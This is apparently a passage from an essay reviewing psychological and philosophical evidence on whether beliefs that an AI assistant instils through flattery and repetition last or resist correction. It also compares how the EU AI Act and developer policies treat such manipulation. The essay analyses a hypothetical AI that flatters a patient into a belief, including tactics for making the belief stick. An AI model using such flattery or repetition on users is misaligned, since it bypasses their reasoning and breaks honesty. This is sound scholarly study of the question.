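However, a belief that didn't come from evidence may still give way to it. A hungry man may believe a restaurant is open because he wants it to be, but he will stop believing it when he finds the door locked. The flattered patient might change her mind just as quickly if she read that a large trial had found no benefit. On Green's account, indoctrination aims partly to produce resistance to evidence. Experiments would be needed to find out whether flattery produces that resistance.

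Classrooms are a poor place to test this. If students can't be argued out of a belief, their teacher may have made them stubborn, or they may have been stubborn already. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the kind of influence each person receives.

### Defending answers they never gave

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) changed people's political opinions by giving them false reports of their own answers. In the first experiment, 140 people at Lund University in Sweden marked on a scale how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to put the state back in charge of schools. The survey tablet secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. An experimenter then went over four answers with each participant, including the two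 altered ones. Half of the participants only had to say where they stood, while the others also had to explain why. All of them could correct any answer that looked wrong.

Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own. Many of those asked to explain themselves gave reasons for opinions they had never expressed, which psychologists call confabulation. Everyone rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. A second experiment used the same procedure with 232 people, who accepted 50% of the altered answers. The table gives the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer.

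| Answers | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted, first experiment | 73% | 41% |
| Altered and accepted, second experiment | 67% | 47% |
| Never altered, first experiment | 11% | 12% |
| Never altered, second experiment | 13% | 17% |

A single misreported answer still affected people's opinions a week later, though less than at first. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants' other opinions, friends or usual news sources may have pulled them back towards their earlier views, or that they forgot. Nobody presented them with a counter-argument, so the experiments don't show that such opinions can resist evidence.

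Misreporting someone's answers also differs from flattering her. Strandberg and colleagues think participants responded sensibly to strange evidence about themselves, since a person who is told that she supported a policy has some reason to infer that she supports it. But she has learned nothing about whether the policy is good, so her new opinion still resembles an installed belief.

Psychologists call people's failure to notice such switches choice blindness, and the same laboratory had found it before. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports that 69% of participants in an experiment on moral opinions missed at least one of two reversals, and that people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants noticed no more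 than 22% of their altered answers during a Swedish election campaign.

Results from other countries give less support to the idea that the new opinions are firm. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a version in Argentina and, unlike the Swedish researchers, found no change in how people intended to vote. Their participants were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Someone who is unsure of an opinion from the start may not defend it strongly. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

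### Learned likings

An assistant's warmth might make the patient feel better about the medicine without affecting what she thinks of the trials. Psychologists can produce this kind of liking by conditioning, for example by showing people a meaningless shape alongside pleasant pictures until they come to like the shape. To see whether the liking lasts, psychologists can then show the shape alone (extinction) or with unpleasant pictures (counterconditioning).

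*The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* combines experiments on a variant in which people's likings depend on what follows their own actions. The training had a large effect on what they liked, a difference of 1.25 standard deviations (*d* = 1.25). The researchers then tried four forms of extinction and two of counterconditioning. These procedures changed the likings in only some experiments, and in three they strengthened them. These three results are weak evidence, because the researchers had designed the procedures mainly to undo the effects of a different kind of training.

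If beliefs worked like these likings, a second flatterer might fail to reverse a belief that the first had produced. This would be a problem for the fragility argument, which assumes that the kind of cue that produced a belief can easily reverse it. But a patient can like a pill and still doubt that it prevents strokes, so results about liking may not apply to belief.

### Repeated statements

The flattering assistant also relied on repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants and finds a small effect after correcting for publication bias. Repetition is also a symmetric technique, because it makes both true and false statements more believable.

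*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested how long the effect lasts, using data from 567 British adults. Participants first sorted 64 obscure trivia statements by topic, without judging whether they were true. They then rated some of these statements, mixed with new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They did this again after a day, a week and a month, with different statements each time.

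At first, participants rated the repeated statements 0.68 points higher than the new ones. The gap was 0.39 points after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month, so about four-fifths of the effect had gone by then. An earlier meta-analysis found that delay made no difference, but it relied mostly on comparisons between studies that used different people and tasks.

Participants had read each repeated statement only once before they rated it. An assistant that made the same claim every day would keep renewing the effect. But if the patient stopped using the assistant, she might lose most of the extra confidence within weeks, even if nobody contradicted the claim.

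While it lasts, the effect can survive contrary information. Henderson and colleagues cite earlier findings that repetition makes statements seem truer even to people who know the right answer, and even after researchers have labeled the statements true or false. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* describes experiments in which people who judged the accuracy of headlines on first reading them were less affected by repetition later. This prevents the effect, but it may do little for a patient who has already heard her assistant's claim a hundred times.

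### Beliefs that survive correction

Research on misinformation tests more directly whether evidence can remove a belief. Researchers typically give participants a false claim, correct it and measure how much the participants still rely on it. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of the false claims. But the remaining effect was very small (a correlation of −.05, where 0 would mean no effect) and barely reached statistical significance.

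Other researchers have found that false claims keep much more of their influence after being corrected. In *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, Chan and colleagues found that corrections had large effects (*d* between 1.14 and 1.33), but that the influence remaining afterward was also large (*d* between 0.75 and 1.06). The remaining influence that Walter and Tukachinsky found would be only about 0.1 on the same scale.

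A belief can seem fragile or stubborn depending on the comparison. Researchers can compare people who received a correction with people who heard only the false claim, which shows how much the correction helped. They can also compare the corrected group with people who never heard the claim, which shows how much influence it still has. A correction may greatly weaken a belief without eliminating it.

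Researchers have recently disagreed about whether these two comparisons should be combined. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín combined them for misinformation about science, counting any remaining influence against the corrections, and found an average effect that did not differ reliably from zero. Butler and colleagues objected that the comparisons measure different things and that other researchers had wrongly concluded that corrections don't work. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend their method but say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. They estimate the benefit at *d* = 0.39 on the first comparison alone.

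Laboratory studies may also make correction look too easy. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found a correlation of .48 between correction and belief when researchers had made up the misinformation, but only .14 when it came from the real world. Corrections can also wear off. *You don't have to tell a story!* found that they generally had larger effects when researchers tested people immediately than after a delay. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them, and works best when it explains in detail why a claim is wrong.

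Evidence therefore affects these beliefs, though it doesn't always remove them completely. But many of them may not have been non-evidential in Green's sense. A person who reads a false report and has no reason to doubt it relies on testimony, much as the patient does when she believes her cardiologist. To show that installed beliefs are especially stubborn, researchers would have to compare them with beliefs based on testimony.

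Walter and Tukachinsky's results suggest that reasons and cues can both make a belief harder to correct. Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, which is usually a good reason to believe something, and when people had heard it several times, which often isn't. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. If the same is true of accurate beliefs, the flattering assistant, or anyone who took control of it, would be well placed to talk its user out of believing in her medicine.

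### When people supply their own reasons

If a friend asks the flattered patient why she takes the medicine, she might say that her father had a stroke, that her doctor looked worried about her blood pressure, and that companies have to test drugs before they sell them. She is unlikely to mention that her assistant admires her good sense. The reasons she gives are relevant, even though they are not what persuaded her. Her belief is now connected to other things she thinks, and she can answer a sceptic, so it has lost two of the weaknesses that the fragility argument attributes to it.

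Her new reasons may also protect the belief if she finds out about the flattery. When she asks herself why she believes in the medicine, she will remember her father and her doctor, and she may sincerely conclude that the compliments made no difference.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, people who had explained an altered answer were still about 20 points from their original position a week later, on a 100-point scale. Those who had only acknowledged it were about 10 points away. *Debunking* comes closer to testing stubbornness, because it examines how people respond to evidence. It finds that false claims had more lasting influence, and corrections less effect, when people had come up with reasons for the claims.

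It is less clear why supplying reasons has this effect. In their second experiment, Strandberg and colleagues timed the explanations, which took between 36 and 255 seconds. People who spoke for longer about an answer they had accepted did not change their opinions more. Those who gave reasons may have thought harder about the issue than those who gave none, or stating a position aloud may have committed them to it.

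Asking for reasons can also backfire on a manipulator. In both experiments, people who had to explain their answers corrected a larger share of the altered answers than people who didn't, by about ten percentage points, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Trying to defend an opinion may lead some people to realize they don't hold it and others to talk themselves into it.

A benevolent manipulator that wanted its user's belief to last could therefore flatter her and then ask her to explain in her own words why the medicine makes sense. In a way, she would be tying down her true opinion with reasons, as Socrates wanted people to do. But she would be choosing the reasons to fit a conclusion she had already reached, and she could justify taking a useless pill in the same way.

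### Two kinds of belief, two kinds of attack

Supporters of the fragility argument usually imagine a second flatterer attacking an installed belief, while those who think such beliefs are stubborn imagine someone attacking it with evidence. Both could be right. A belief may rest on evidence or on cues, and an opponent may attack it with either, so there are four cases to compare.

A belief can be both stubborn and fragile, as one more case in the earlier odds example shows. Both patients started at 90%, but the example left out how the flattered patient would respond to a large new trial that found no benefit. Suppose she pays little attention to trials and divides her odds of 9 to 1 by only 1.5. Her new odds are 6 to 1, or 86%. The table lists this invented figure with the earlier ones, on the assumption that the informed patient's reasons partly protect her from flattery.

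| Patient | After a new trial finds no benefit | After a second assistant flatters her into doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Informed patient | 50% | 75% |
| Flattered patient | 86% | 50% |

Of the two beliefs, the flattered patient's is harder to change with evidence and easier to change with flattery. If real people behaved like this, she would ignore a trial that should change her mind and follow compliments that shouldn't. Her stubbornness would help her only if the evidence were misleading, for example because someone had faked the trial.

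The experiments cover these four cases unevenly. Research on corrections mostly concerns beliefs that rest on evidence and meet contrary evidence, if trusting a report counts as having evidence. It shows that even these beliefs can be somewhat stubborn. The closest results for beliefs that rest on cues and meet evidence come from repeated statements that still seemed truer after researchers had identified the false ones. But most of these statements were trivia, and a patient may pay more attention to evidence about her own health.

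Choice blindness experiments may show what happens when a misleading cue contradicts a belief that someone holds for reasons. Participants already had political opinions when a tablet misreported their answers, and they accepted about half of the reversals. They were more likely to correct an answer if they had been confident in it. But Strandberg and colleagues did not measure whether people had good reasons for their original opinions, so the experiments can't show whether having good reasons made people less likely to accept a reversal.

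The most important case for the fragility argument is a belief that rests on one cue and is attacked with another, as when a second assistant flatters the flattered patient. None of these studies tests that case for beliefs. The nearest evidence is the counterconditioning results, which are mixed and concern likings. The later ratings in the choice blindness and repetition experiments don't help, because they show what happens when nobody deliberately attacks the belief.

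Researchers could cover all four cases by extending the test of fragility described earlier, so that half of each group gets contrary evidence instead of contrary flattery. Both groups would need to start out equally confident. If both views are right, the informed people will change their minds more than the flattered people when given contrary evidence, and less when given contrary flattery. If installed beliefs are simply stubborn, the flattered people will change their minds less in both cases.

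## The view that the wrong lies in the influence itself

The fragility and habit arguments are objections to flattery based on what may happen afterwards. Some people think flattering a patient into a belief wrongs her at the time, whether or not it ever harms her.

An imagined case without the harmful effects can test this view. An assistant compliments a patient until she believes, correctly, that her medicine lowers the risk of stroke. She believes it for the rest of her life, connects it with what she knows about blood pressure, and can answer a sceptical friend by citing trial results she once skimmed. Later flatterers can't talk her out of it, though good evidence could. A week after the conversation, she is no more inclined than before to believe people who compliment her. In a parallel life, an assistant brings her to the same belief by explanation, with the same results.

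Many people would say she has a complaint in the first life that she lacks in the second. If they are right, the fragility and habit arguments can't explain her complaint. It resembles that of a woman whose neighbour reads her diary while she is out, puts it back and never uses what he learned.

The case needs two more stipulations. First, the trial results must never have persuaded her, even though she can recite them. If they gradually became her real reason for the belief, it would no longer be an installed belief, and she could complain only about how it began. Second, the assistant must do this only once, without anyone finding out, because widespread manipulation by good systems would deprive other people of a warning sign.

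Even then, people's reactions may be a poor guide. They know that flattery usually has a catch, and they may find it hard to set this aside when imagining a case without one. An explanation of what is wrong with the influence would help more than another example.

### A choice that someone else explains

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch offers such an account. He asks why a nudge can seem disrespectful even when it is open, leaves every option available and helps people do what they want. He first distinguishes two values that people call autonomy: sovereignty, which means having the final say, and non-alienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments. A dieter who gives in to a dessert has the final say but acts against his commitment to the diet. If his son takes the dessert away, the dieter keeps to his diet but loses the final say.

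In Enoch's main example, a man keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting. The owner of his cafeteria knows this and moves the bacon away from eye level, and the man takes something else. He could still have had the bacon, and he followed his religion, so he kept his sovereignty and his non-alienation. But any explanation of why he didn't take the bacon would have to mention the owner. If he had resisted bacon at eye level, the explanation would only have to mention that the choice was his and that he keeps kosher.

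Enoch models his diagnosis on a popular theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if she reached the truth because she thought well. Similarly, a skilled archer achieves less if she hits the bullseye by fluke than if she hits it because of her skill. Enoch applies the same idea to autonomy: a choice is fully autonomous only if it fits the person's commitments because she was in control. The owner's nudge weakens the connection between the person's control and that fit.

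The flattered patient is in the same position as the diner. She wants to avoid a stroke, she decides for herself to take the medicine, and her decision serves her aim. But she takes it because an assistant flattered her. That would still be the explanation if her belief lasted for decades or if she were later taught to defend it.

This can be true even if the assistant doesn't exploit any weakness. Enoch imagines someone who brings up holidays only after a good dinner, when his partner is more agreeable. Even if she reasons better after dinner, Enoch thinks his timing arguably reduces her autonomy. So a developer couldn't fully answer the objection by showing that compliments help patients think better.

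However, the same test seems to count against honest help. The informed patient takes her medicine because an assistant showed her the trials, so a good explanation of her choice mentions an assistant too. Enoch discusses a similar case, in which someone tells the diner that a dish contains bacon, and replies that the information becomes part of the diner's reasoning instead of bypassing it. He concedes that this is a different condition from the one he set out to defend. Enoch therefore needs the distinction between rational and non-rational influence to condemn flattery while approving of explanation, so his account faces the hard cases for that distinction, such as framing and vivid films.

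### When a loss of autonomy is a wrong

On Enoch's view, autonomy comes in degrees. He imagines an employer who gives his staff good reasons to save for retirement but does so in a deep voice, because he knows people trust deep voices. The staff's decision to save is partly their own and partly the result of the voice. An amusing lecturer slightly reduces her students' autonomy in the same way. Enoch accepts that people rarely choose with as much autonomy as they could have.

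Enoch finds some loss of autonomy even in nudges that people know about or use on themselves. If a cafeteria put up a sign explaining that it had placed the salads at eye level, its customers would be more autonomous than without the sign, but less than if nobody were nudging them. Similarly, an assistant that announced its flattery would reduce the patient's loss without removing it. He also finds a loss when a government uses nudges to counteract manipulative advertising, because the government would respect people more by exposing how the advertising works. If a charming neighbour has put the patient off her medicine, an assistant would likewise respect her more by pointing out what he is doing than by charming her into taking it again.

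A loss of autonomy isn't always a wrong. Enoch suggests that a nudge wrongs someone only if the nudger owes it to her not to affect her autonomy in that way, which depends on their relationship. Partners usually owe it to each other not to bypass each other's reasoning entirely, but it's acceptable for them to smile when they suggest a holiday. Even when a nudge wrongs someone in this way, stronger considerations may justify it.

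Whether the assistant wrongs the patient therefore depends on what it owes her. If she asks whether her medicine works, she is trusting the assistant to tell her what the evidence shows, and a company that offers a medical assistant has arguably taken on a duty to tell her that. If she has signed up for an app that promises to charm her into taking her pills, she has agreed to be charmed. She loses some autonomy, on Enoch's view, but probably nobody wrongs her.

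### From choices to beliefs

Enoch's examples are about choices, and it is less clear that the account applies to belief. He quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who says that we prefer "truth whose presence is the work of our intellect" to truth we get by luck or from someone else. Enoch finds this plausible, but in his draft *Why Isn't (Purely) Epistemic Autonomy of Value?* (2023) he doubts that forming one's own beliefs has the same kind of value as making one's own choices.

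The draft contrasts choosing a romantic partner with judging a piece of mathematics. A woman might sensibly choose her own partner even if she knew her mother would choose better. But suppose she thinks a formula is a theorem, and a colleague she knows is a much better mathematician says it isn't. If she sticks to her own opinion because she wants to think for herself, she is irrational. Enoch compares this to judging a liquid's temperature with a finger instead of an accurate thermometer. By the same reasoning, a patient shouldn't disbelieve a reliable cardiologist just to make up her own mind.

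This seems to weaken the case against the flattering assistant. If the patient has no reason to insist on working out the truth herself, it is hard to see why she should mind being steered to it. Enoch answers by separating a person's reasons for believing something from other people's reasons not to interfere. He imagines a man who trusts television personalities with deep voices far too much. A friend keeps the man busy while an especially misleading one is on air, so that his political beliefs will be more accurate. Enoch thinks the friend offends against the man's autonomy, which is a reason not to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

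The objection to flattery can therefore stand even if the patient's belief is as good as any other, because it concerns how the assistant treated her. It also explains why relying on a cardiologist is different. The patient exercises her autonomy when she decides to trust the cardiologist because she judges that the cardiologist knows more, but she never decided to let the assistant's compliments influence her belief.

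### Judging influence by where it leads

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, takes the opposite approach and defines manipulation by its effects. His definitions refer to "semi-ideal conditions", in which a person has seen all the publicly available information relevant to a question or choice and had enough time to think about it. He doesn't assume that the person reasons well, because then someone else would have to decide what good reasoning is.

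Tarsney defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and as manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse there. Suppose a patient who had studied all the trials would be 90% confident that the medicine works. Flattery that raises her confidence from 50% to 90% is not deceptive by this definition. Flattery that raises it from 85% to 99% is deceptive, because it leaves her 9 points away from 90% instead of 5.

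If she would also endorse taking the medicine, the flattery isn't manipulative either. She then has no complaint in the imagined case, and on these definitions she wouldn't have one even if the belief were fragile.

But flattery can give someone a belief she would hold if fully informed and still lead her to a choice she would not make. A patient might, if fully informed, agree that the medicine prevents strokes but still prefer a slightly higher risk to daily dizziness. Someone who gets her to take it by complimenting her good sense has manipulated her, even though the compliments also gave her a true belief.

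Tarsney considers a rival definition that counts influence as manipulative if it bypasses rational deliberation. He objects that people might believe a very trustworthy AI system without deliberating, and that a system might lead people to wise beliefs by appealing to their intuitions. The point about trust doesn't show that flattery is acceptable, since someone who trusts a reliable source has a reason to believe it. The point about intuitions is harder to answer, because an intuition can be a good guide even when the person can't explain it.

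Tarsney objects to some benevolent manipulation, such as an AI system hiding evidence about side effects to preserve people's well-founded belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerating the short-term benefits of exercise to get people to do it. He argues that allowing such paternalism would mean training AI systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. His standard is therefore what the person herself would endorse.

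A developer who wanted to justify flattery by this standard would have to predict what each patient would endorse. The surest way to find out is to show the patient the evidence and give her time to think, which would make the flattery unnecessary.

The definition also allows a stricter reading. By "endorse", Tarsney means approve as rational or otherwise appropriate in the person's actual circumstances. A fully informed patient might say that she should have stayed at 50%, since she had heard only compliments. In that case the flattery did deceive her. Tarsney probably doesn't intend this reading, since he expects that what people endorse will usually match what they would believe once informed. But it would let someone who accepts his definition object to how a belief came about.

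His practical proposals would make flattery harder to hide. He suggests requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the model and prompt that produced it, and training other AI systems to add missing context. If a developer had written a prompt telling an assistant to flatter patients, the patients could read that instruction.

### How the rules divide

Laws and developers' policies disagree in a similar way about whether manipulation must lead to a bad outcome. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) list four conditions, all of which must hold:

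1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

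The flattering assistant might meet the first three conditions if its compliments had a strong enough effect. But it doesn't meet the fourth if the medicine suits the patient. If she forms a belief and never acts on it, the assistant may not meet the third either, because the ban concerns behaviour.

The European Commission nevertheless justifies the ban largely by appealing to respect. It says the ban protects human dignity and autonomy and should stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise describes the underlying goal as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. By this reasoning, the flattered patient has grounds for complaint, but the law gives her a remedy only if she is likely to suffer significant harm.

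Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause harm, and so suggests that the law may permit manipulation for the user's benefit. The European Commission says explicitly that no such intention is necessary, and that the ban can cover manipulation a system learned without anyone intending it. A well-meaning company could therefore break the law if its assistant flattered someone into taking a medicine that was dangerous for her.

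The conclusion about harmless flattery still seems right. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes a later paragraph of the guidelines that places uses unlikely to cause significant harm "in principle outside the scope of the prohibitions". The guidelines also exempt lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as long as the system's aims and how it works are explained. *Recital 29* of the Act adds that common, lawful advertising should not in itself count as harmful manipulation.

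Other laws may still apply. The European Commission notes that under EU consumer law even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. A company that used flattery to sell an effective medicine might therefore break consumer law without breaking the AI Act. The Council of the EU's (2026) amending regulation added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but it didn't change the wording on manipulation.

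Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices also leaves out harmless flattery. King contrasts this with "beneficial (rational) persuasion", which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest. The flattering assistant doesn't fit that description either, because it offers no evidence. In King's example, one model gives people facts and improves their health, while another frightens them and damages it. The models differ in both method and result, so the example can't show which difference matters. The definition describes what the company's researchers test for, so Google DeepMind might still object to an assistant that falls outside it.

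Anthropic's rule that Claude must not bypass people's rational agency applies even if the belief is true and the person benefits, so it does not have this gap. The rule is worded in terms of respect for people as reasoners.

| Standard | Does it condemn the flattering assistant if the patient suffers no harm? | What the standard appeals to |
|---|---|---|
| Enoch | She loses some autonomy, but whether this wrongs her depends on what the assistant owes her | Respect |
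| Tarsney | No, if she would endorse her belief and choice once informed | Consequences, judged by her own standards |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | Respect, but only where significant harm is likely |
| Google DeepMind's definition | No | Consequences |
| Anthropic's rule for Claude | Yes | Respect |

### The reply from consequences

People who object to flattery because of its consequences can accept that the imagined patient has a complaint and still think the case matters little for policy. A developer deciding whether to allow flattery can't tell in advance which patients will keep their beliefs and which will form bad habits. If flattery usually does harm, a general rule against it may be justified even though it forbids some harmless flattery.

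The concerns about fragility and bad habits also apply for people who don't accept a right to autonomy. Imagine a health official who flatters patients into taking their medicine. He cares about preventing strokes and doesn't mind how patients come to take it. Telling him that flattery undermines autonomy gives him no reason to stop, but he has one if the next flatterer will talk his patients out of the medicine, or if a hostile system will exploit the habits he has encouraged.

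Enoch accepts that thinking for oneself can have good consequences. It may improve people's cognitive abilities and protect them from blindly following political leaders, and a group of experts may be more reliable if its members don't all defer to the best one. The official could value these benefits without thinking that autonomy matters for its own sake. Enoch denies only that they fully explain why people want to choose their own partners.

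The reply is weak because it depends on the facts. If experiments showed that flattery produced lasting beliefs and no bad habits, the official would lose most of his reasons against it and might decide to use it on everyone. Someone who thinks flattery wrongs the patient would still object, and might object more strongly. Enoch holds that the more a nudge affects what people do, the more it generally reduces their autonomy. On this view, an assistant whose compliments almost always worked would damage its users' autonomy more than one whose compliments often failed, even if the users kept their true beliefs for life.

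## Psychological evidence on which beliefs last and resist attack

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether the way someone comes to hold an attitude affects how long it lasts and how well it resists attack. The best-known theory is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They first developed it to explain why only some messages have lasting effects. Elaboration is the amount of careful thought a person gives to a message's content.

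### Two routes to persuasion

A person on the model's central route thinks carefully about the information she considers relevant, compares it with what she already knows and judges its merits. On the peripheral route, she relies on a cue, such as a speaker's charm or expertise. The cue may make her feel good about the proposal, or it may let her judge the proposal by a rule such as "experts are usually right". The two routes are the ends of a continuum.

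How much a person thinks about an argument depends on whether she wants to and whether she can. Petty and Cacioppo imagine people hearing the US Treasury Secretary argue for a tax reform. One man goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and works out what he would owe, while another supports the reform because he trusts the Secretary. Even someone who cares a lot may fall back on cues if he can't follow the arguments. The flattered patient probably cares about her health, but her assistant gives her no trial results to think about.

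The assistant's repetition may also discourage her from thinking. In *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, Garcia-Marques and Mackie found that strong and weak arguments affected people differently when the message was new to them, but not when repetition had made it familiar.

The model's seventh and last postulate matters most for the fragility argument. It holds that attitudes formed mostly by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counter-persuasion better than attitudes formed mostly by cues. Petty and Cacioppo give several reasons. Someone who thinks about an argument draws repeatedly on what she knows about the subject, which strengthens the links between her ideas and makes them easier to recall when she needs to defend her view. She may also be more confident because she remembers having thought it through.

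This prediction compares people persuaded equally by the same message. It is also about attitudes, which Petty and Cacioppo define as general evaluations of people, objects and issues. As with the conditioning experiments, the results may not carry over to factual beliefs, such as the belief that a medicine lowers the risk of stroke.

### Opinions ten days later

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion* (Chaiken, 1980) reports an early test of whether persuasion lasts, using something close to flattery. Chaiken recruited 207 students at the University of Massachusetts and analysed the answers of 183. Each student read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch from two terms to three. The administrator first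 either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or complained that they were neither, then gave two or six arguments.

About half of the students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, while the others expected to discuss something else. About ten days later, a caller who claimed to be running a campus opinion survey asked them about the topic again. The table shows how far their opinions had moved towards the administrator's on a 15-point scale.

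| Did the student expect to discuss the topic? | Administrator | Change at first | Change about ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Likable | 2.48 | 2.78 |
| Yes | Unlikable | 1.88 | 1.54 |
| No | Likable | 2.59 | 1.65 |
| No | Unlikable | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The students in the third row are most like the flattered patient. They had little reason to think about the topic and had just read praise of people like themselves. They lost over a third of their initial change, the only statistically reliable drop in the table. Students who had read the same praise but expected a discussion lost none of theirs.

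However, the third group kept nearly two-thirds of the change after ten days. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a popular summary, says the peripheral route produces "a short-lived attitude change". This claim is stronger than Chaiken's results justify.

The experiment also has weaknesses. The later survey used a five-point scale, which Chaiken converted to match the scale from the first session. At that first session, students who expected a discussion responded to the number of arguments, and the others responded to the administrator's likability, as Chaiken had predicted, but the differences between the two groups were not statistically reliable. Students also rated the likable administrator as more expert and trustworthy, and his apparent expertise predicted their opinions better than his attractiveness did, so some of them may have been responding to perceived competence.

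A second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, found clearer signs that people rely on likability when a topic matters less to them. Students who thought the three-term system might arrive in five years moved 4.68 points after one argument from a likable speaker and 2.18 after five arguments from an unlikable one. Students who thought it might arrive the following year moved slightly more after the five arguments, but the difference was not reliable. Chaiken did not measure how long these changes lasted.

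Nobody in either experiment tried to talk the students out of their new opinions, so the results show only whether those opinions faded on their own. The fragility argument is also about whether such opinions can be reversed.

### Thinking and resistance

Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) studied both persistence and resistance by comparing people who differ in need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They concluded that changed attitudes last longer and withstand attack better in people who enjoy thinking more, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. But experimenters can't randomly assign need for cognition, and people who enjoy thinking may also know more or have had more practice in arguing.

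In *Let Me Think about It*, Valli and Nai (2022) studied how people respond when their views are challenged. They asked 528 Americans about a proposal that parties should voluntarily put forward women in at least 30% of contested congressional races. Supporters then read a senator's case against the quota, and opponents read a case for it that reversed the same arguments. People who put more effort into resisting changed their minds less, and this effort made a bigger difference when they also thought carefully.

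No single way of resisting explained the result. Valli and Nai considered eight strategies, including looking for flaws in the argument, getting angry, thinking badly of the senator and telling oneself that nothing he said could make a difference. They measured how people resisted but didn't tell them how to resist, so the study can't show that the effort caused the resistance. It does suggest that a belief may survive an attack for reasons that have little to do with evidence. A flattered patient who is fond of her assistant might simply get angry with anyone who criticises it.

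People who resist an attack on a belief can also become more certain of it, though experiments have found this mainly in people who think carefully. If the informed patient answers one sceptical friend, she may be more confident when she meets the next. The flattered patient might also keep her belief after the first conversation, but she would be less likely to gain confidence from it.

### Beliefs that nobody questions

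Mill worried that people can't defend a truth they have never heard anyone dispute. The American psychologist William J. McGuire built a research programme on a similar idea. He assumed that some beliefs look strong but are vulnerable because they have been "overprotected". People keep such beliefs by avoiding arguments against them, so they get no practice in answering those arguments.

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this in 1961 on cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people rarely question them, such as the belief that it is good to brush your teeth often. Some participants saw weak arguments against a truism along with refutations. Others saw only arguments in favour of the truism, or received no preparation. A few days later, they all faced a strong attack on the truism, and those who had seen the refutations changed their minds least. The researchers compared this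 preparation to vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one, and their theory became known as inoculation theory.

The original report gave too few statistics for later researchers to calculate the size of the effect. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands, after publishing their plan. The two truisms were that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that it is very important to invest in education. The students rated these from 1 to 15, where 10 to 12 meant "probably true" and 13 to 15 meant "definitely true". Two to seven days later, they read attacks of about 750 to 800 words and rated the truisms again.

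| Preparation | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections with refutations | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The middle row is a problem for the fragility argument, which depends on reasons protecting a belief. Students who had read several hundred words of supporting arguments started with the highest ratings, but after the attack their ratings were barely higher than those of students who had read nothing. This fits Mill's view that people also need answers to objections. An assistant that shows only favourable trial results doesn't provide those answers.

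Supporting arguments may still help when combined with refutations. McGuire (1961) reasoned that a refutation protects a belief against new objections mainly by prompting people to look for support for it, which supporting arguments then supply. He therefore predicted that the two would work better if the refutation came first. On this view, the explaining assistant should first raise and answer the worry about dizziness, then show its user how many strokes the medicine prevented.

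The replication found a modest benefit, with inoculated students rating the truisms only about half a point higher than the others after the attack. On the truism about antibiotics, their ratings fell by 1.06 points, compared with 1.40 for students with no preparation. That difference could easily be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues excluded 188 students who rated either truism below 10 at the first session. The students gave those ratings after reading the preparatory essays, so the exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

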